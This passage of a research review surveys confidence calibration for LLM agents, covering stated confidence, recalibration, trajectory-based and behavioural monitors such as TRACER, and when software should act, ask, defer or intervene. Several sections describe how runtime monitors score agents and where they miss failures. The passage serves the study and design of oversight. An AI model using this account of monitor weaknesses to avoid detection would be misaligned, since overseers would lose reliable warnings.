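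The agents' confidence estimates fell during the run, by about as much in runs that succeeded as in runs that failed. Claude's average went from 0.58 to 0.37 to 0.17, ending below its actual success rate, and it fell slightly more in the successful runs. Only Gemini's estimates became better at ranking successful runs above failed ones, with the AUROC rising from 0.49 to 0.64. A program that asked for help whenever confidence dropped would have interrupted successful runs as well as failing ones.

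Polling several models would not have fixed the overconfidence, because the three models made the same forecast on 87% of tasks before starting them, and only 13% of those shared forecasts were right. Favouritism towards their own work doesn't explain the overconfidence. In a small comparison, GPT rated its own patches 23 points higher than Gemini's, but Gemini also rated GPT's patches higher than its own, by 19 points.

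*Blind Spots* (2026) found a smaller gap for one strong open model, GLM-5.2. It overestimated its success rate by 13 points before starting a set of command-line tasks, and by 15 points before starting a harder set. For the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B, the gaps were 38 and 41 points. All the models lowered their estimates on the harder set, but by less than their success rates fell.

### Early and late scores in research tasks

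Results for search agents are more encouraging, but only at the end of the run. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, gave a search engine and a page reader to five open-weight models with between 27 billion and a trillion parameters. Each model attempted 646 questions eight times. The questions came from BrowseComp and its Chinese counterpart, which ask for facts that take persistent searching to find, and from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. The agent stated a confidence from 0 to 100 with every tool call.

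At the final step, stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through the run, stated confidence and every score computed from token probabilities averaged 0.60 or lower, and at 90% of the run they were all still below 0.70. Kimi K2.6, the largest model, did somewhat better than the others, with 0.67 at the halfway point. A classifier that combined five scores did no better than stated confidence alone.

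Li and colleagues attribute the weak early scores to changes of direction. In one run, the agent had to identify a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. It first searched for headmasters who became ambassadors (confidence 70, then 65), then switched to searching for the laureate's school (60), and then combined the clues (55). This led it to the right man, and its confidence rose to 95 as it confirmed the answer. The early scores were for searches that the agent later abandoned, so they had little bearing on the final answer.

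Phrases like "let me try a different approach" marked at least one change of approach in 87% of BrowseComp runs, with an average of 8.5 per run. Before the last change, confidence was almost unrelated to the outcome, with a rank correlation below 0.15. Five steps after it, the correlation was between 0.3 and 0.5. For one model on BrowseComp, confidence became more predictive after the last change on easy, medium and hard questions alike. This is good evidence that confidence is more informative once the agent stops changing its approach, though the agent has also read more by then, which may explain some of the improvement.

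The wording of the prompt is a possible weakness, because the prompt was about how likely the next step was to turn up useful information rather than whether the run would succeed. But when Li and colleagues asked one of the models about the final answer instead, in two ways, its early scores were still weak.

The final confidence scores ranked runs well but were poorly calibrated. Average confidence was 77% halfway through and 65% at the end, but only 31% of the runs succeeded. A designer who took these scores at face value would accept far too many wrong answers. Treating a final confidence below 0.9 as a warning would catch 76% of the failures, and 88% of the warnings would be correct. At the halfway point, the same rule would flag nearly every run, and 64% of its warnings would be correct, which is little better than the 62% of runs that fail anyway.

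The researchers then compared two ways of acting on the score. One method paused the agent whenever its confidence fell below 0.8 and had it reflect and replan. The other let the agent finish, then restarted the task if the final confidence was below 0.9, telling the agent that its previous answer was probably wrong. For a similar number of steps, restarting gave higher accuracy with both models and on all three question sets.

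Restarting works for search because reading web pages changes nothing. A travel program that has already paid a change fee can't go back to the original booking for free, so it needs a useful confidence score before it acts. Results are more encouraging on Terminal-Bench, where agents work at a command line and their actions have lasting effects. For three of the models, confidence stated halfway through a run had an AUROC between 0.66 and 0.78. Changes of direction were also rarer, at about two per run, which fits the explanation.

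### A baseline that knows only the step number

Long runs tend to fail, so any score that falls as a run continues will seem to predict failure. To test whether stated confidence adds anything beyond run length, Lin and colleagues compared it with a logistic regression whose only input was the current step number.

In the first experiment, Qwen2.5-32B had up to six steps to answer each of 300 HotpotQA questions, which require facts from more than one article. At each step, it estimated the chance that its final answer would be right. At step 1, the average estimate was 0.166 below the success rate. The estimates then rose steadily relative to the success rate, and at step 6 the average was 0.320 above the success rate of the runs that got that far.

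These figures imply that the agent's average estimate fell only slightly, from about 0.49 to about 0.45. The success rate of the runs still going fell much further, from 0.66 to 0.13. The agent became overconfident because it did not lower its estimate enough as a run continued.

Lin and colleagues add several caveats. Only 15 runs reached step 6, and two of them succeeded. The model dates from 2024. The step number varied little, since 201 of the 300 runs had exactly three steps. The step number still gave better-calibrated estimates than the agent, with an ECE of 0.046 against 0.125, while the agent ranked runs slightly better. Neither difference is statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

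They repeated the test with a newer model on the same questions, and with two small models in ALFWorld, a simulated household where the agent has 50 steps to complete a chore. The gap in the table is the average estimate minus the success rate, so a positive number means overconfidence.

| Model and task | Success rate | Early gap | Late gap | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, step number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
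| Qwen2.5-32B, questions | 66% | −0.10 | +0.29 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, questions | 72% | +0.25 | +0.61 | Above step number | 0.50 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, household | 51% | −0.12 | +0.42 | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, household | 32% | +0.30 | +0.83 | 0.29 | 0.77 |

Every model was overconfident late in its runs, but only the two Qwen models were underconfident early. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered more questions correctly than the 2024 model but was worse calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.248. Its late overconfidence was measured from only 13 estimates. For this model, stated confidence ranked runs clearly better than the step number, which was useless because the runs were so short and uniform.

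In the household tasks, the step number is a strong baseline for predicting failure because successful runs stop early and failing ones use up the step budget. Llama's stated confidence was worse than chance at separating successful runs from failing ones. Its average confidence rose from about 0.6 in the first ten steps to more than 0.8 in the last ten, when most of the successful runs had already finished.

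In the household experiment, the researchers used a hand-coded planner that can calculate how many steps remain to the goal to find the first step in each run that moved the agent further away. At that step, the models' average confidence in their action was 0.86 for Qwen and 0.84 for Llama. In about 60% of the runs with an error, the agent later got back to where it had been. Only 10% of Qwen's and 8% of Llama's went on to succeed, because the agents had used too much of their budget undoing the error.

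### Calibrated steps and uncalibrated runs

As the coin-flip example showed, multiplying perfectly calibrated step scores can give the wrong probability for the whole run. The size of the error depends on the correlation ρ between the steps' outcomes. For two steps with success rates p₁ and p₂,

P(both right) = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose the travel program picks the right booking in 90% of requests and charges the right fee in 90%. The formula then gives a probability of 0.81 + 0.09ρ that both are right. This is 0.90 if both errors always fall on the same requests (ρ = 1) and 0.80 if they never do (ρ ≈ −0.11). The product of the step scores is 0.81 in both cases.

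In the household runs with Qwen3.5-9B, Lin and colleagues multiplied the actual success rates of the steps to estimate the chance of a run without a wrong move. The estimate was 0.49 for 20 steps and 0.14 for 50, while the real shares were 0.62 and 0.27, so the estimate was proportionally further off at 50 steps. Errors clustered in the same runs, which left more of the other runs clean than the estimate suggests.

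Stated confidence adds a larger error in the other direction. In a separate test, a model answered chains of four unrelated questions. Its ECE was 0.16 to 0.20 on single questions, but 0.36 to 0.53 on whole chains when the researchers multiplied its confidences. In the one condition where the answers' errors were measurably correlated, overconfidence in single answers accounted for 0.47 of the overestimate and the correlation for only 0.05. So a designer who multiplies stated confidences should probably worry about overconfidence in single answers before correlation between them. The alternative is to estimate the whole run's chance of success directly, which requires past runs with known outcomes.

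### What recalibration can repair

A designer can use such past runs to correct an overconfident score. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve that converts scores into observed success rates. Isotonic regression fits any curve that never slopes downwards. If the score already ranks cases in the right direction, both methods keep that order, apart from some ties, so they can fix the score's calibration but can't improve its discrimination.

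When Kaddour and colleagues told reviewers to look for bugs, the expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude, while the average cost of a review rose from $0.23 to $0.52. For GPT, the prompt lowered the estimates by about the same amount for good and bad patches, so it added no information about which patches were good. Applying Platt scaling to the ordinary reviews gave an ECE of 0.01.

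For Claude and Gemini, the estimates fell more for bad patches than for good ones. That would improve how they rank patches, but the samples are too small to be sure. One failed patch shows how this could happen. It added a field to the list of data that a library catalogue fetches. The ordinary reviewer gave it 85%. The reviewer looking for bugs gave it 25%, because it traced the code further and found that a later function would leave the field out of the response.

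Recalibration can also leave a score that is calibrated but can't distinguish successes from failures. After isotonic regression, Llama's estimates for household tasks in the study by Lin and colleagues had an ECE below 0.001 but an AUROC of 0.498, because the curve had moved nearly every estimate to 0.11, the success rate over all steps. On HotpotQA, a single curve fitted to all steps cut the ECE from 0.125 to 0.028 but left overconfidence in the late steps almost unchanged. Designers who recalibrate should therefore check early and late steps separately.

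Recalibration needs little data. On HotpotQA, recalibrating with 25 labelled runs improved calibration in about three quarters of trials, and using 200 improved it in almost all of them. More labels did not improve the ranking.

### Scores built from the whole run

A score needs new information to rank runs better. Holistic Trajectory Calibration, the method Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) present in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, draws this information from the token probabilities of every step. It computes 48 features of a finished run, including how confidence changes from step to step, how much it varies within a step, its level at the start and end, and the number of steps. A logistic regression trained on past runs turns the features into a probability of success.

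They tested the method on eight benchmarks, mostly factual and reasoning questions, with models such as GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1. The table compares the method with stated confidence on three of the benchmarks: SimpleQA (short factual questions), GPQA (graduate-level science) and Humanity's Last Exam.

| Benchmark | ECE, stated | ECE, whole run | AUROC, stated | AUROC, whole run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
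| SimpleQA | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| GPQA | 0.454 | 0.102 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.656 | 0.031 | 0.61 | 0.64 |

Calibration improves by a large margin, but ranking improves only modestly. Humanity's Last Exam shows the largest gain in calibration and the smallest in ranking. Part of the calibration gain comes from fitting the scores to known outcomes. On GPQA, a one-parameter correction of the last step's token probabilities cut their expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.424 to 0.139, while AUROC, which measures ranking, stayed at 0.61.

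The calibration also does not always carry over to new tasks. Zhang and colleagues trained the method on multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro and applied it to Humanity's Last Exam. Its AUROC was as good as that of a version trained directly on Humanity's Last Exam, but its ECE was 0.50 rather than 0.03. Training on a wide mix of tasks seems to help. A version trained on seven benchmarks had an ECE of 0.118 on an eighth, GAIA, which requires planning and tool use. A version trained on GAIA itself had a higher ECE, 0.142, but ranked runs better, with an AUROC of 0.69 against 0.65. These tests used finished runs, so they support using the score to accept or reject a result but do not show that it would help an agent choose its next step.

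TRACER, from Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *TRACER*, looks for trouble in the agent's behaviour as well as in its token probabilities. It scores each step of a conversation by its most worrying signal:

step risk = max(U, αR, βT, γC)

U is the average of −ln p over the content words, ignoring common words, numbers and highly predictable tokens. R measures how closely the agent's message repeats a recent one, multiplying semantic similarity by word overlap so that listing several flights in the same format does not count as a loop. T is the distance in meaning between a tool call and its result, and C is the distance between the agent's message and the user's reply. The weights α, β and γ set how much each signal counts.

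The score for the run then combines the average risk of the riskiest steps with the risk of the single worst one:

run risk = (1 − w) × average of the riskiest steps + w × worst step

Suppose a run has ten steps: one with a risk of 0.9, one with 0.7 and eight with 0.1. If the score uses the riskiest fifth of the steps and w is 0.5, the run's risk is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.85. A plain average would be only 0.24, because the eight low-risk steps would pull the score down despite the two high-risk ones.

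Tayebati and colleagues tested the score on the airline, retail and telecom tasks of tau2-bench, with Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini. Its AUROC ranged from 0.67 to 0.81, compared with 0.53 to 0.69 for the best of four other scores in each setting, usually semantic entropy. The improvement appeared for every model and domain, which makes it more convincing than any single figure would.

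The claim of early warning needs more care because the rates behind it cover only failed runs. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the score passed its alarm threshold within the first 20% of the run in 97% of failed retail tasks and 68% of failed airline tasks, but an alarm that went off in every run would reach 100%. For comparison, the score's AUROC on whole retail runs was 0.67, and a score with that AUROC cannot flag 97% of failures without also flagging at least 31% of successes.

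Some independent evidence supports watching an agent's behaviour. Li and colleagues had a second model look for repeated failed searches in GLM-4.7's BrowseComp runs. Halfway through a run, the second model's warnings had an AUROC of 0.68, against 0.56 for the agent's own confidence. At the end, the agent's confidence was better, at 0.93 against 0.81. This was one agent on one benchmark, but it suggests using an outside monitor during the run and the agent's own rating once it has finished.

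### Training on task outcomes

Another approach is to change the model. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards that shape its later behaviour. Besides the reward for success, each step earned a reward for its stated confidence c:

reward = 1 − (c − Y)²

If an agent states confidence c in a run whose true chance of eventual success is p, its average reward is 1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)², which is highest when c equals p. With a true chance of 0.3, an agent that says 0.3 earns 0.79 on average, and one that says 0.9 earns 0.43. Training with this reward needs no extra labels, since it already runs each task several times and checks the results.

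A first version trained Qwen2.5-7B on recorded runs from household tasks, text adventures and online shopping. The AUROC of its stated confidence rose from near chance to 0.68, 0.72 and 0.85. But a baseline that used only the step number and the length of the output reached 0.79, 0.86 and 0.80, so the trained confidence beat it only in shopping. Training did add something beyond these two cues, because with their influence removed, the trained confidence still had AUROCs of 0.63 to 0.81, while the untrained one was close to chance.

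Hathidara then trained the agent on its own live runs in the household. Over the first three steps, where the step number is no help, the AUROC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79, depending on the version of the reward. The ECE over all steps fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, and the agent still completed about 20% of its tasks. Much of the fall in ECE has a simple cause. Average confidence dropped from 0.48 to between 0.08 and 0.16, close to the 6% of steps that belonged to successful runs. (This is lower than 20% because failed runs last longer.)

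An AUROC normally mixes two abilities, distinguishing easy tasks from hard ones and distinguishing good attempts from bad attempts at the same task. The study measures them separately. In the household, training improved the ranking of tasks, which the agent could now do from its first step. The ranking of attempts at the same task did not reliably improve, with an AUROC of 0.61 before training and between 0.59 and 0.66 after. In the text adventures, the AUROC for attempts at the same task rose by 0.27 at the first step and 0.07 over the first three steps, but the gain vanished over the full run.

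This kind of training would help the travel program identify the kinds of request it handles badly and hand them over at once, but it would help much less in detecting that this particular change has gone wrong.

### Whether the results conflict

Studies seem to conflict most clearly on scores at the end of a run, where Li and colleagues found an average AUROC of 0.85 and Kaddour and colleagues found 0.51 to 0.58. Small samples don't explain the gap, because the 95% intervals around the lower results reach only 0.70 for GPT and 0.67 for Claude. Code being harder to judge than search results doesn't fully explain it either, because final confidence had AUROCs of 0.79 to 0.87 on Terminal-Bench, which also tests agents that write and run commands.

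A more likely explanation is that the scorers had different evidence. The agents on Terminal-Bench rated their own runs after seeing what their commands did. The reviewers of the SWE-bench Pro patches could only read the code, and a wrong patch can look plausible. The models also differed, so this explanation is still a guess. It would be easy to test by letting the same reviewers run the tests available to a developer.

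The findings on early warnings conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different signals. The weak results halfway through a run are for stated confidence and token probabilities, while TRACER and the outside monitor track repetition and failed actions, which can appear long before the agent lowers its estimate. Researchers can also identify the halfway point only after the run ends, since an agent at step 12 cannot tell whether its run will last 15 steps or 60. It can always tell, however, when it is about to submit an answer.

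Differences between tasks explain much of the rest. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, stated confidence predicted failure better than the step number on short runs of questions, but worse on household tasks, where failing runs last longest. Most of these studies also compare runs across different tasks, so part of a high AUROC may come from recognising hard tasks, as it did in Hathidara's experiment. This could only partly explain the search results, because when Li and colleagues grouped BrowseComp questions by difficulty, GLM-4.7's confidence five steps after its last change of direction still had AUROCs between 0.74 and 0.82.

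None of these studies covers the models that lead the field in December 2026. The closest are the test of Gemini 3.1 Pro, which used short runs of factual questions, and the coding study, whose three models were frontier models at the start of the year. Both found severe overconfidence. The strong final scores come from open-weight models, and the evidence for TRACER, Holistic Trajectory Calibration and training on outcomes comes from older or smaller models.

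An agent can become less overconfident just by succeeding more often, without getting better at judging its own work. If it keeps predicting a 77% chance of success while its success rate climbs from 22% to 70%, its overconfidence almost disappears. The models in *Blind Spots* lowered their estimates too little when tasks became harder, so the overconfidence can return as soon as the agent gets harder work. Designers therefore have to recheck confidence scores against known outcomes for each new model and each new kind of task.

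## Thresholds for acting, asking and handing over

The right threshold for a confidence score depends on the cost of a mistake and on the cost of the alternatives to acting.

### Chow's rule

The basic calculation is the one behind Chow's 1970 rule for pattern recognition. A machine that reads printed characters could name a character or reject it, leaving it for a rescan or a human inspector. In the paper, which Agrawala (1977) reprinted in *Machine Recognition of Patterns*, Chow relates the threshold to three costs: W_c for a correct answer, W_e for an error and W_r for a rejection. If the machine's best answer is right with probability p, accepting it costs on average

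p × W_c + (1 − p) × W_e

The machine should accept the answer if this is no more than W_r. Rearranging gives Chow's rule:

accept if p ≥ 1 − t, where t = (W_r − W_c) / (W_e − W_c)

If a correct answer has a loss of 0, an error a loss of 50 and a rejection a loss of 10, then t is 0.2 and the threshold is 0.8. If the loss for an error is 100, the threshold rises to 0.9. The threshold does not depend on the machine's accuracy, though a more accurate machine will pass it more often.

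The value t also determines how many errors each additional rejection prevents. At a threshold of 0.8, the cases just below the line are right about 80% of the time, so sending 100 of them to a person prevents about 20 errors. At 0.98, the same 100 reviews prevent only about two. With two possible answers, the more likely one always has a probability of at least 0.5, so the machine should never reject if a rejection costs more than half as much as an error. For example, if calling a member of staff costs 30 and a wrong booking costs 50, a travel program choosing between Boston and Denver would never call.

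Chow's rule is optimal only if the probabilities are exact, which *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) calls impossible in practice. That paper describes an alternative that picks the thresholds with the lowest total cost on labelled cases, and cites studies in which this method did better than Chow's rule on real data. Chow's rule can still tolerate some error, however, because an estimate only has to fall on the correct side of the threshold. With a threshold of 0.8, for example, *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that it makes no difference whether the true probability is 0.88 or 0.96.

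### Acting, asking or doing nothing

Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), worked out when software should act, ask or do nothing. His example, LookOut, read a user's incoming email and offered to put appointments in the calendar. A text classifier estimated the probability p that the user wanted this help with the message on the screen. Horvitz then gave each outcome a value between 0 and 1. The values below are invented.

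| Program's choice | User wants an appointment | User does not |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Ask | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Do nothing | 0.4 | 0.8 |

The expected value of acting is p, that of asking is 0.6 + 0.3p, and that of doing nothing is 0.8 − 0.4p. The program should choose the option with the highest expected value, so it should do nothing when p is below 0.29, ask when p is between 0.29 and 0.86, and act when p is higher. If it could not ask, there would be a single threshold at 0.57. Asking helps most near that point, where acting and doing nothing have about the same expected value. If questions were so annoying that both values for asking fell by more than 0.2, the program should never ask.

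The thresholds depend on the situation. An unwanted calendar window does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, so the threshold for acting rises. When the user is in a hurry, missing a chance to help does more harm, so the threshold falls. LookOut let users enter their own values or set the two thresholds directly. If it could not work out the exact time of a meeting, it took the less risky step of opening the calendar at the right week instead of guessing an hour. A travel program could similarly hold a seat before paying for it.

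LookOut's users could always answer its question because they knew whether they wanted an appointment, but an agent's users may not have the information the agent needs.

### Why one score supports different actions

In the flight example, suppose a wrong change costs 50, asking the customer costs 2 and a staff review costs 10. Reviewers get 1% of cases wrong. If the customer knows the answer, asking her cuts the chance of error to 5%. The table shows the expected costs when the program's confidence is 0.7.

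| Action | Calculation | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 0.30 × 50 | 15 |
| Send for review | 10 + 0.01 × 50 | 10.5 |
| Ask, and the customer knows | 2 + 0.05 × 50 | 4.5 |
| Ask, she does not know, then act | 2 + 0.30 × 50 | 17 |
| Ask, she does not know, then send for review | 2 + 10.5 | 12.5 |

When the program is too unsure to act, it should ask if the doubt is about which trip she means, and go straight to review if the doubt is about the fare rules. The confidence it needs before acting is 1 − 4.5/50 = 0.91 when the alternative is a useful question, and 1 − 10.5/50 = 0.79 when the alternative is a review. At a confidence of 0.85, it should therefore ask which trip she means but act on its own reading of the fare rules.

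The program often will not be sure which kind of doubt it has. Let q be the probability that the customer can answer. If the program asks first and sends the case for review when she cannot answer, the expected cost is 4.5q + 12.5(1 − q). This is below 10.5 whenever q is above 0.25, so asking can be worthwhile even when she probably cannot answer. The calculation assumes she admits when she does not know.

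A second score can help the program choose. In Sun's directory search, the program keeps one score for whether it has enough information and another for whether it is on the right track. It asks for another detail if the first score is low, and switches to another candidate if the second is low. Sun's framework also lets the designer rule out some actions before the program compares the rest, which is useful when nobody trusts the cost estimates enough to base a large payment on them.

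These calculations can lead to the wrong choice if the confidence score is too high. Suppose a program reports 0.95 confidence on requests that it gets right only 70% of the time. It calculates an expected cost of 2.5 for acting, which is lower than for any alternative, so it acts. The true expected cost is 15. Over 1,000 such requests, it makes 300 wrong changes instead of the 50 implied by its score. The total cost is 15,000, compared with 10,500 for sending every request for review and 4,500 for asking, if the customers know the answers. The 25-point gap between confidence and accuracy is smaller than most of the gaps Kaddour and colleagues measured in coding agents. However, a program that reports 0.99 and is right 93% of the time loses nothing here, because acting has the lowest expected cost at both levels.

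### Learning to defer

A fixed error rate of 1% is unrealistic, because people are better at some cases than at others. Learning to defer, which Madras and colleagues introduced in 2018, takes this into account. As Lin and colleagues describe it, the method trains a model and a handover rule together to minimise the average of

(1 − r) × model's loss + r × (person's loss + cost of asking)

Here r is 1 if the system hands the case over and 0 if it keeps it. If the person is right with probability m, the costs above imply that the program should hand over when

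50(1 − p) > 50(1 − m) + 10

This simplifies to m − p > 0.2, so handing over is better only if the person is more than 20 percentage points more likely than the program to be right. With m fixed at 0.99, the threshold for p is 0.79, as before. But a staff member who reads "move my Friday flight" is no more likely than the program to pick the trip the customer means. If each has a 50% chance of being right, the expected loss is 25 for acting and 35 for handing over, so low confidence alone is a poor reason to involve a person.

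If the model and the handover rule are trained together, training can also focus on the cases the model will keep. But training software cannot directly minimise a count of errors, because the count changes in jumps, so researchers minimise a smooth substitute. Mozannar and Sontag showed in 2020 that common substitutes based on confidence can miss the best combination of model and handover rule, even with unlimited data. They corrected this by adding "hand over" to the answers the model can give.

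These results cover single decisions. In a longer run, the agent also has to decide when to hand over. Lin and colleagues note that help is usually most valuable before an irreversible action. If the travel program waits, it may turn out not to need help, but it may also pay for the wrong flight in the meantime.

### Estimating whether an intervention would help

Many monitoring systems predict whether a run will fail and intervene when the predicted risk passes a threshold. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, argue that this is the wrong quantity to predict. Their argument has five steps:

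1. An intervention is worth making if its expected result, after costs, is better than the result of letting the agent continue.
2. A failure score covers only what happens if the agent continues.
3. Two runs can have the same risk of failure, although an intervention would rescue one and not the other.
4. A rule based only on the failure score has to treat both runs alike, so it will make the wrong choice in at least one of them.
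5. Recalibration cannot separate the runs, because it converts equal scores into equal scores.

They conclude that a monitor should estimate the intervention advantage:

advantage = expected result with the intervention − expected result of continuing

For example, two flight changes might each have an 82% risk of failure. In one, the program has not yet paid, so a member of staff can still book the right flight. In the other, it has paid a non-refundable fee and the last suitable seat has gone, so calling someone would not help.

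Only the third step needs evidence, since the others follow almost directly from the definitions. If the benefit of an intervention always rises with the risk of failure, a threshold on risk works well. This condition holds in Chow's setting, where every rejection carries the same penalty.

Zhang and colleagues tested the claim by replaying runs in the simulated household ALFWorld up to a chosen step. From the same state, they let the agent continue, handed the task to an expert program, or quit. When the predicted risk of failure was above 0.7, handing over was best in 46% of cases and quitting in 48%, and the risk score did not separate the two groups. Correcting the agent's confidence score cut its calibration error from 0.463 to 0.006 but did not improve the decisions.

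In the main comparison, the researchers changed only what the monitor learned to predict, keeping the inputs, model type and decision rule the same. Regret, the average shortfall from the best action in hindsight, was 0.513 for a monitor that predicted failure and 0.094 for one that predicted the result of intervening. This is strong evidence for the third step in that environment, though the expert was close to ideal.

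A more realistic test used 300 new tasks, with GPT-5.4 taking over when a controller handed off a task. A controller trained on the results of interventions handed over 35% of tasks and succeeded in 45%. The system based on failure risk handed over 48% and succeeded in 37%. Handing over every task led to success in only 40%. But a success scored 1, a failure −1 and quitting 0, and the better controller averaged only 0.03, when quitting every task at once would have scored 0. The agents were also small models. On two sets of reasoning questions, where the intervention was to have the same model check its answer, the new approach hardly helped.

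Interventions can also do harm. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, trained a critic to predict failure, and it reached an AUROC of 0.94. When it predicted trouble, the software either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. On HotpotQA, this cut the success rate of the model MiniMax-M2.1 from 64% to 38.5% or lower. The explanation is simple accounting. If f is the share of runs that fail without help, r the share of those that the intervention rescues, and d the share of successful runs that it ruins, then

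change in success rate = f × r − (1 − f) × d

The change is positive only if f is greater than d/(r + d). For MiniMax, d was about 7.3 times r, so intervening would help only if the agent failed in more than 88% of runs, but it failed in 36%.

Vasudev and colleagues suggest estimating the three rates on about 50 tasks before switching a monitor on. For a small model in ALFWorld, f was 89%, r was 12% and d was 56%, giving a break-even point of 82% and a predicted gain of about 4.5 points. The best method gained 2.8 points on the full set of 202 tasks. The pilot correctly predicted an improvement, but its estimate of d was based on very few runs because the model rarely succeeded.

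A monitor may predict that a run will fail without showing when to intervene. In *From Uncertainty to Action*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) intervened separately at every step before the last in 1,864 runs, using four kinds of help, such as a critic's feedback or an action written by a stronger model. This produced about 82,000 alternative endings. On AppWorld, where agents write code to operate simulated apps, a combination of 14 uncertainty scores identified failing runs with an AUROC of up to 0.73. The scores were much worse at identifying the step where help would do the most good. The most reliable score for this was P(True), the model's own rating of whether its output is true, but its median rank correlation with the benefit of help was only 0.15. The four kinds of help also worked best at different steps.

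Li and colleagues then trained a monitor on the measured benefit of intervening. They set its threshold with a harm budget, a limit on the share of successful runs that it may interrupt. The monitor raised scores in all 12 settings, by 7.8 points on average, and in 11 of them it beat the best of five methods triggered by uncertainty. The gains ranged from 1 point on AppWorld to 26 on household tasks. The largest came from a version that rolls back a finished run, which isn't possible when an action can't be undone, such as paying for a flight. A version that intervened during the run gained up to 19 points.

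Designers who cannot collect so much data can run a small labelled pilot instead. *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?* (2026) compared interventions on nine benchmarks with four models and found that none was best in every case. Using a pilot to choose the benchmarks on which to use a stronger model gave better results than using that model on all of them, and cost less. Choosing by type of task worked better than choosing task by task.

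### Setting a threshold from labelled cases

Sometimes nobody can quantify the harm a mistake would do, but the designer can set an acceptable failure rate. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that uses past cases with known answers to turn that rate into a threshold. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applies it in KnowNo, a system that decides when a robot should ask a person what to do.

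In one example, someone tells the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when a plastic bowl and a metal one are on the counter. A language model writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D, and the software adds a fifth, "an option not listed here". The model then has to pick a letter, and the software reads the probability the model gives each one. Using letters avoids the problem that longer sentences tend to have lower probabilities.

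To set the threshold, the researchers collect scenarios and label the right option in each. For each scenario, the software computes 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right option. It sorts these numbers from smallest to largest and takes the one at position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up, where N is the number of scenarios and ε is the allowed failure rate. With 99 scenarios and a target of 90% (ε = 0.1), that is the 90th number. If it is 0.85, the robot will keep every option with a probability of at least 0.15.

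If the plastic bowl has a probability of 0.55 and the metal one 0.35, both stay on the list, so the robot asks the person to choose. If the probabilities are 0.93 and 0.04, only the plastic bowl stays on the list and the robot acts.

The guarantee holds if the new scenario comes from the same source as the 99 labelled ones. Its number is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the right option is on the list. The guarantee doesn't depend on the model's probabilities being accurate. If they are poor, the lists get longer and the robot asks more often. In Ren and colleagues' experiments, the robot needed 10% to 24% less human help with this method than with the alternatives they tested.

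The 90% guarantee covers all scenarios, including those in which the robot asks. A robot could ask in 80% of scenarios, succeed in all of those, and still meet the target if it were wrong in half of the cases where it acts alone, since 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. The designer should therefore measure the error rate of unassisted actions separately.

The true rate also depends partly on which labelled scenarios happen to be chosen. With 400 scenarios and a 90% target, it typically varies by about 1.5 points between sets, and about one set in a hundred would give a rate below 86%. Ren and colleagues therefore use a slightly stricter threshold, so that the guarantee holds for 99% of possible sets.

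Two assumptions matter more. The first is that the person chooses correctly whenever the right option is on the list, which is reasonable for ambiguous requests but not for facts the person may not know. The second is that future scenarios resemble the labelled ones, so the guarantee for a robot calibrated in one kitchen does not extend to a workshop.

The second assumption also fails within a single task, because each action changes what the robot sees next. If each step has its own guarantee, the only general bound on failure for the whole task is the sum of the steps' failure rates. At 1% per step, a 20-step task could fail up to 20% of the time, and at 5% the bound reaches 100%, which guarantees nothing. Limiting failures to 10% over 20 steps would require 0.5% per step, which takes at least 199 labelled cases.

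KnowNo instead treats a whole task as one case. For each labelled task, the software records the lowest probability the model gave to the right option at any step, and uses these values to set a single threshold for all steps. The target then applies to the complete task. But the lowest of 20 probabilities is usually lower than one picked at random, so the threshold is lower, more options pass it and the robot asks more questions. The designer also needs complete labelled tasks of the kind the robot will meet.

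A related problem is that monitors that check a score after every step risk a false alarm with each check. Lin and colleagues suggest using e-values, a running measure of evidence that stays valid however often the monitor checks it. If nothing is wrong, the chance that an e-value ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. They consider building e-values for agents, whose own actions produce the evidence, an open problem.

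### Moving a threshold to new data

Designers often set a threshold on one dataset and then apply it to different data. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, measured the effect on 19 uncertainty scores. They used 500 questions to find the threshold that would catch a target share of wrong answers, then checked what share it caught on 1,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA. The table gives the average gap between the target and actual shares for Llama-3-8B, over all targets from 0 to 100%.

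| Score | Threshold set on TriviaQA | On other factual questions | On maths problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average token log-probability | 3.0 points | 9.3 | 10.3 |
| Semantic entropy | 3.5 | 6.5 | 7.3 |
| P(True) | 3.5 | 8.7 | 25.5 |
| Classifier on internal states | 4.6 | 2.9 | 14.2 |
| Stated confidence | 17.2 | 18.2 | 28.0 |

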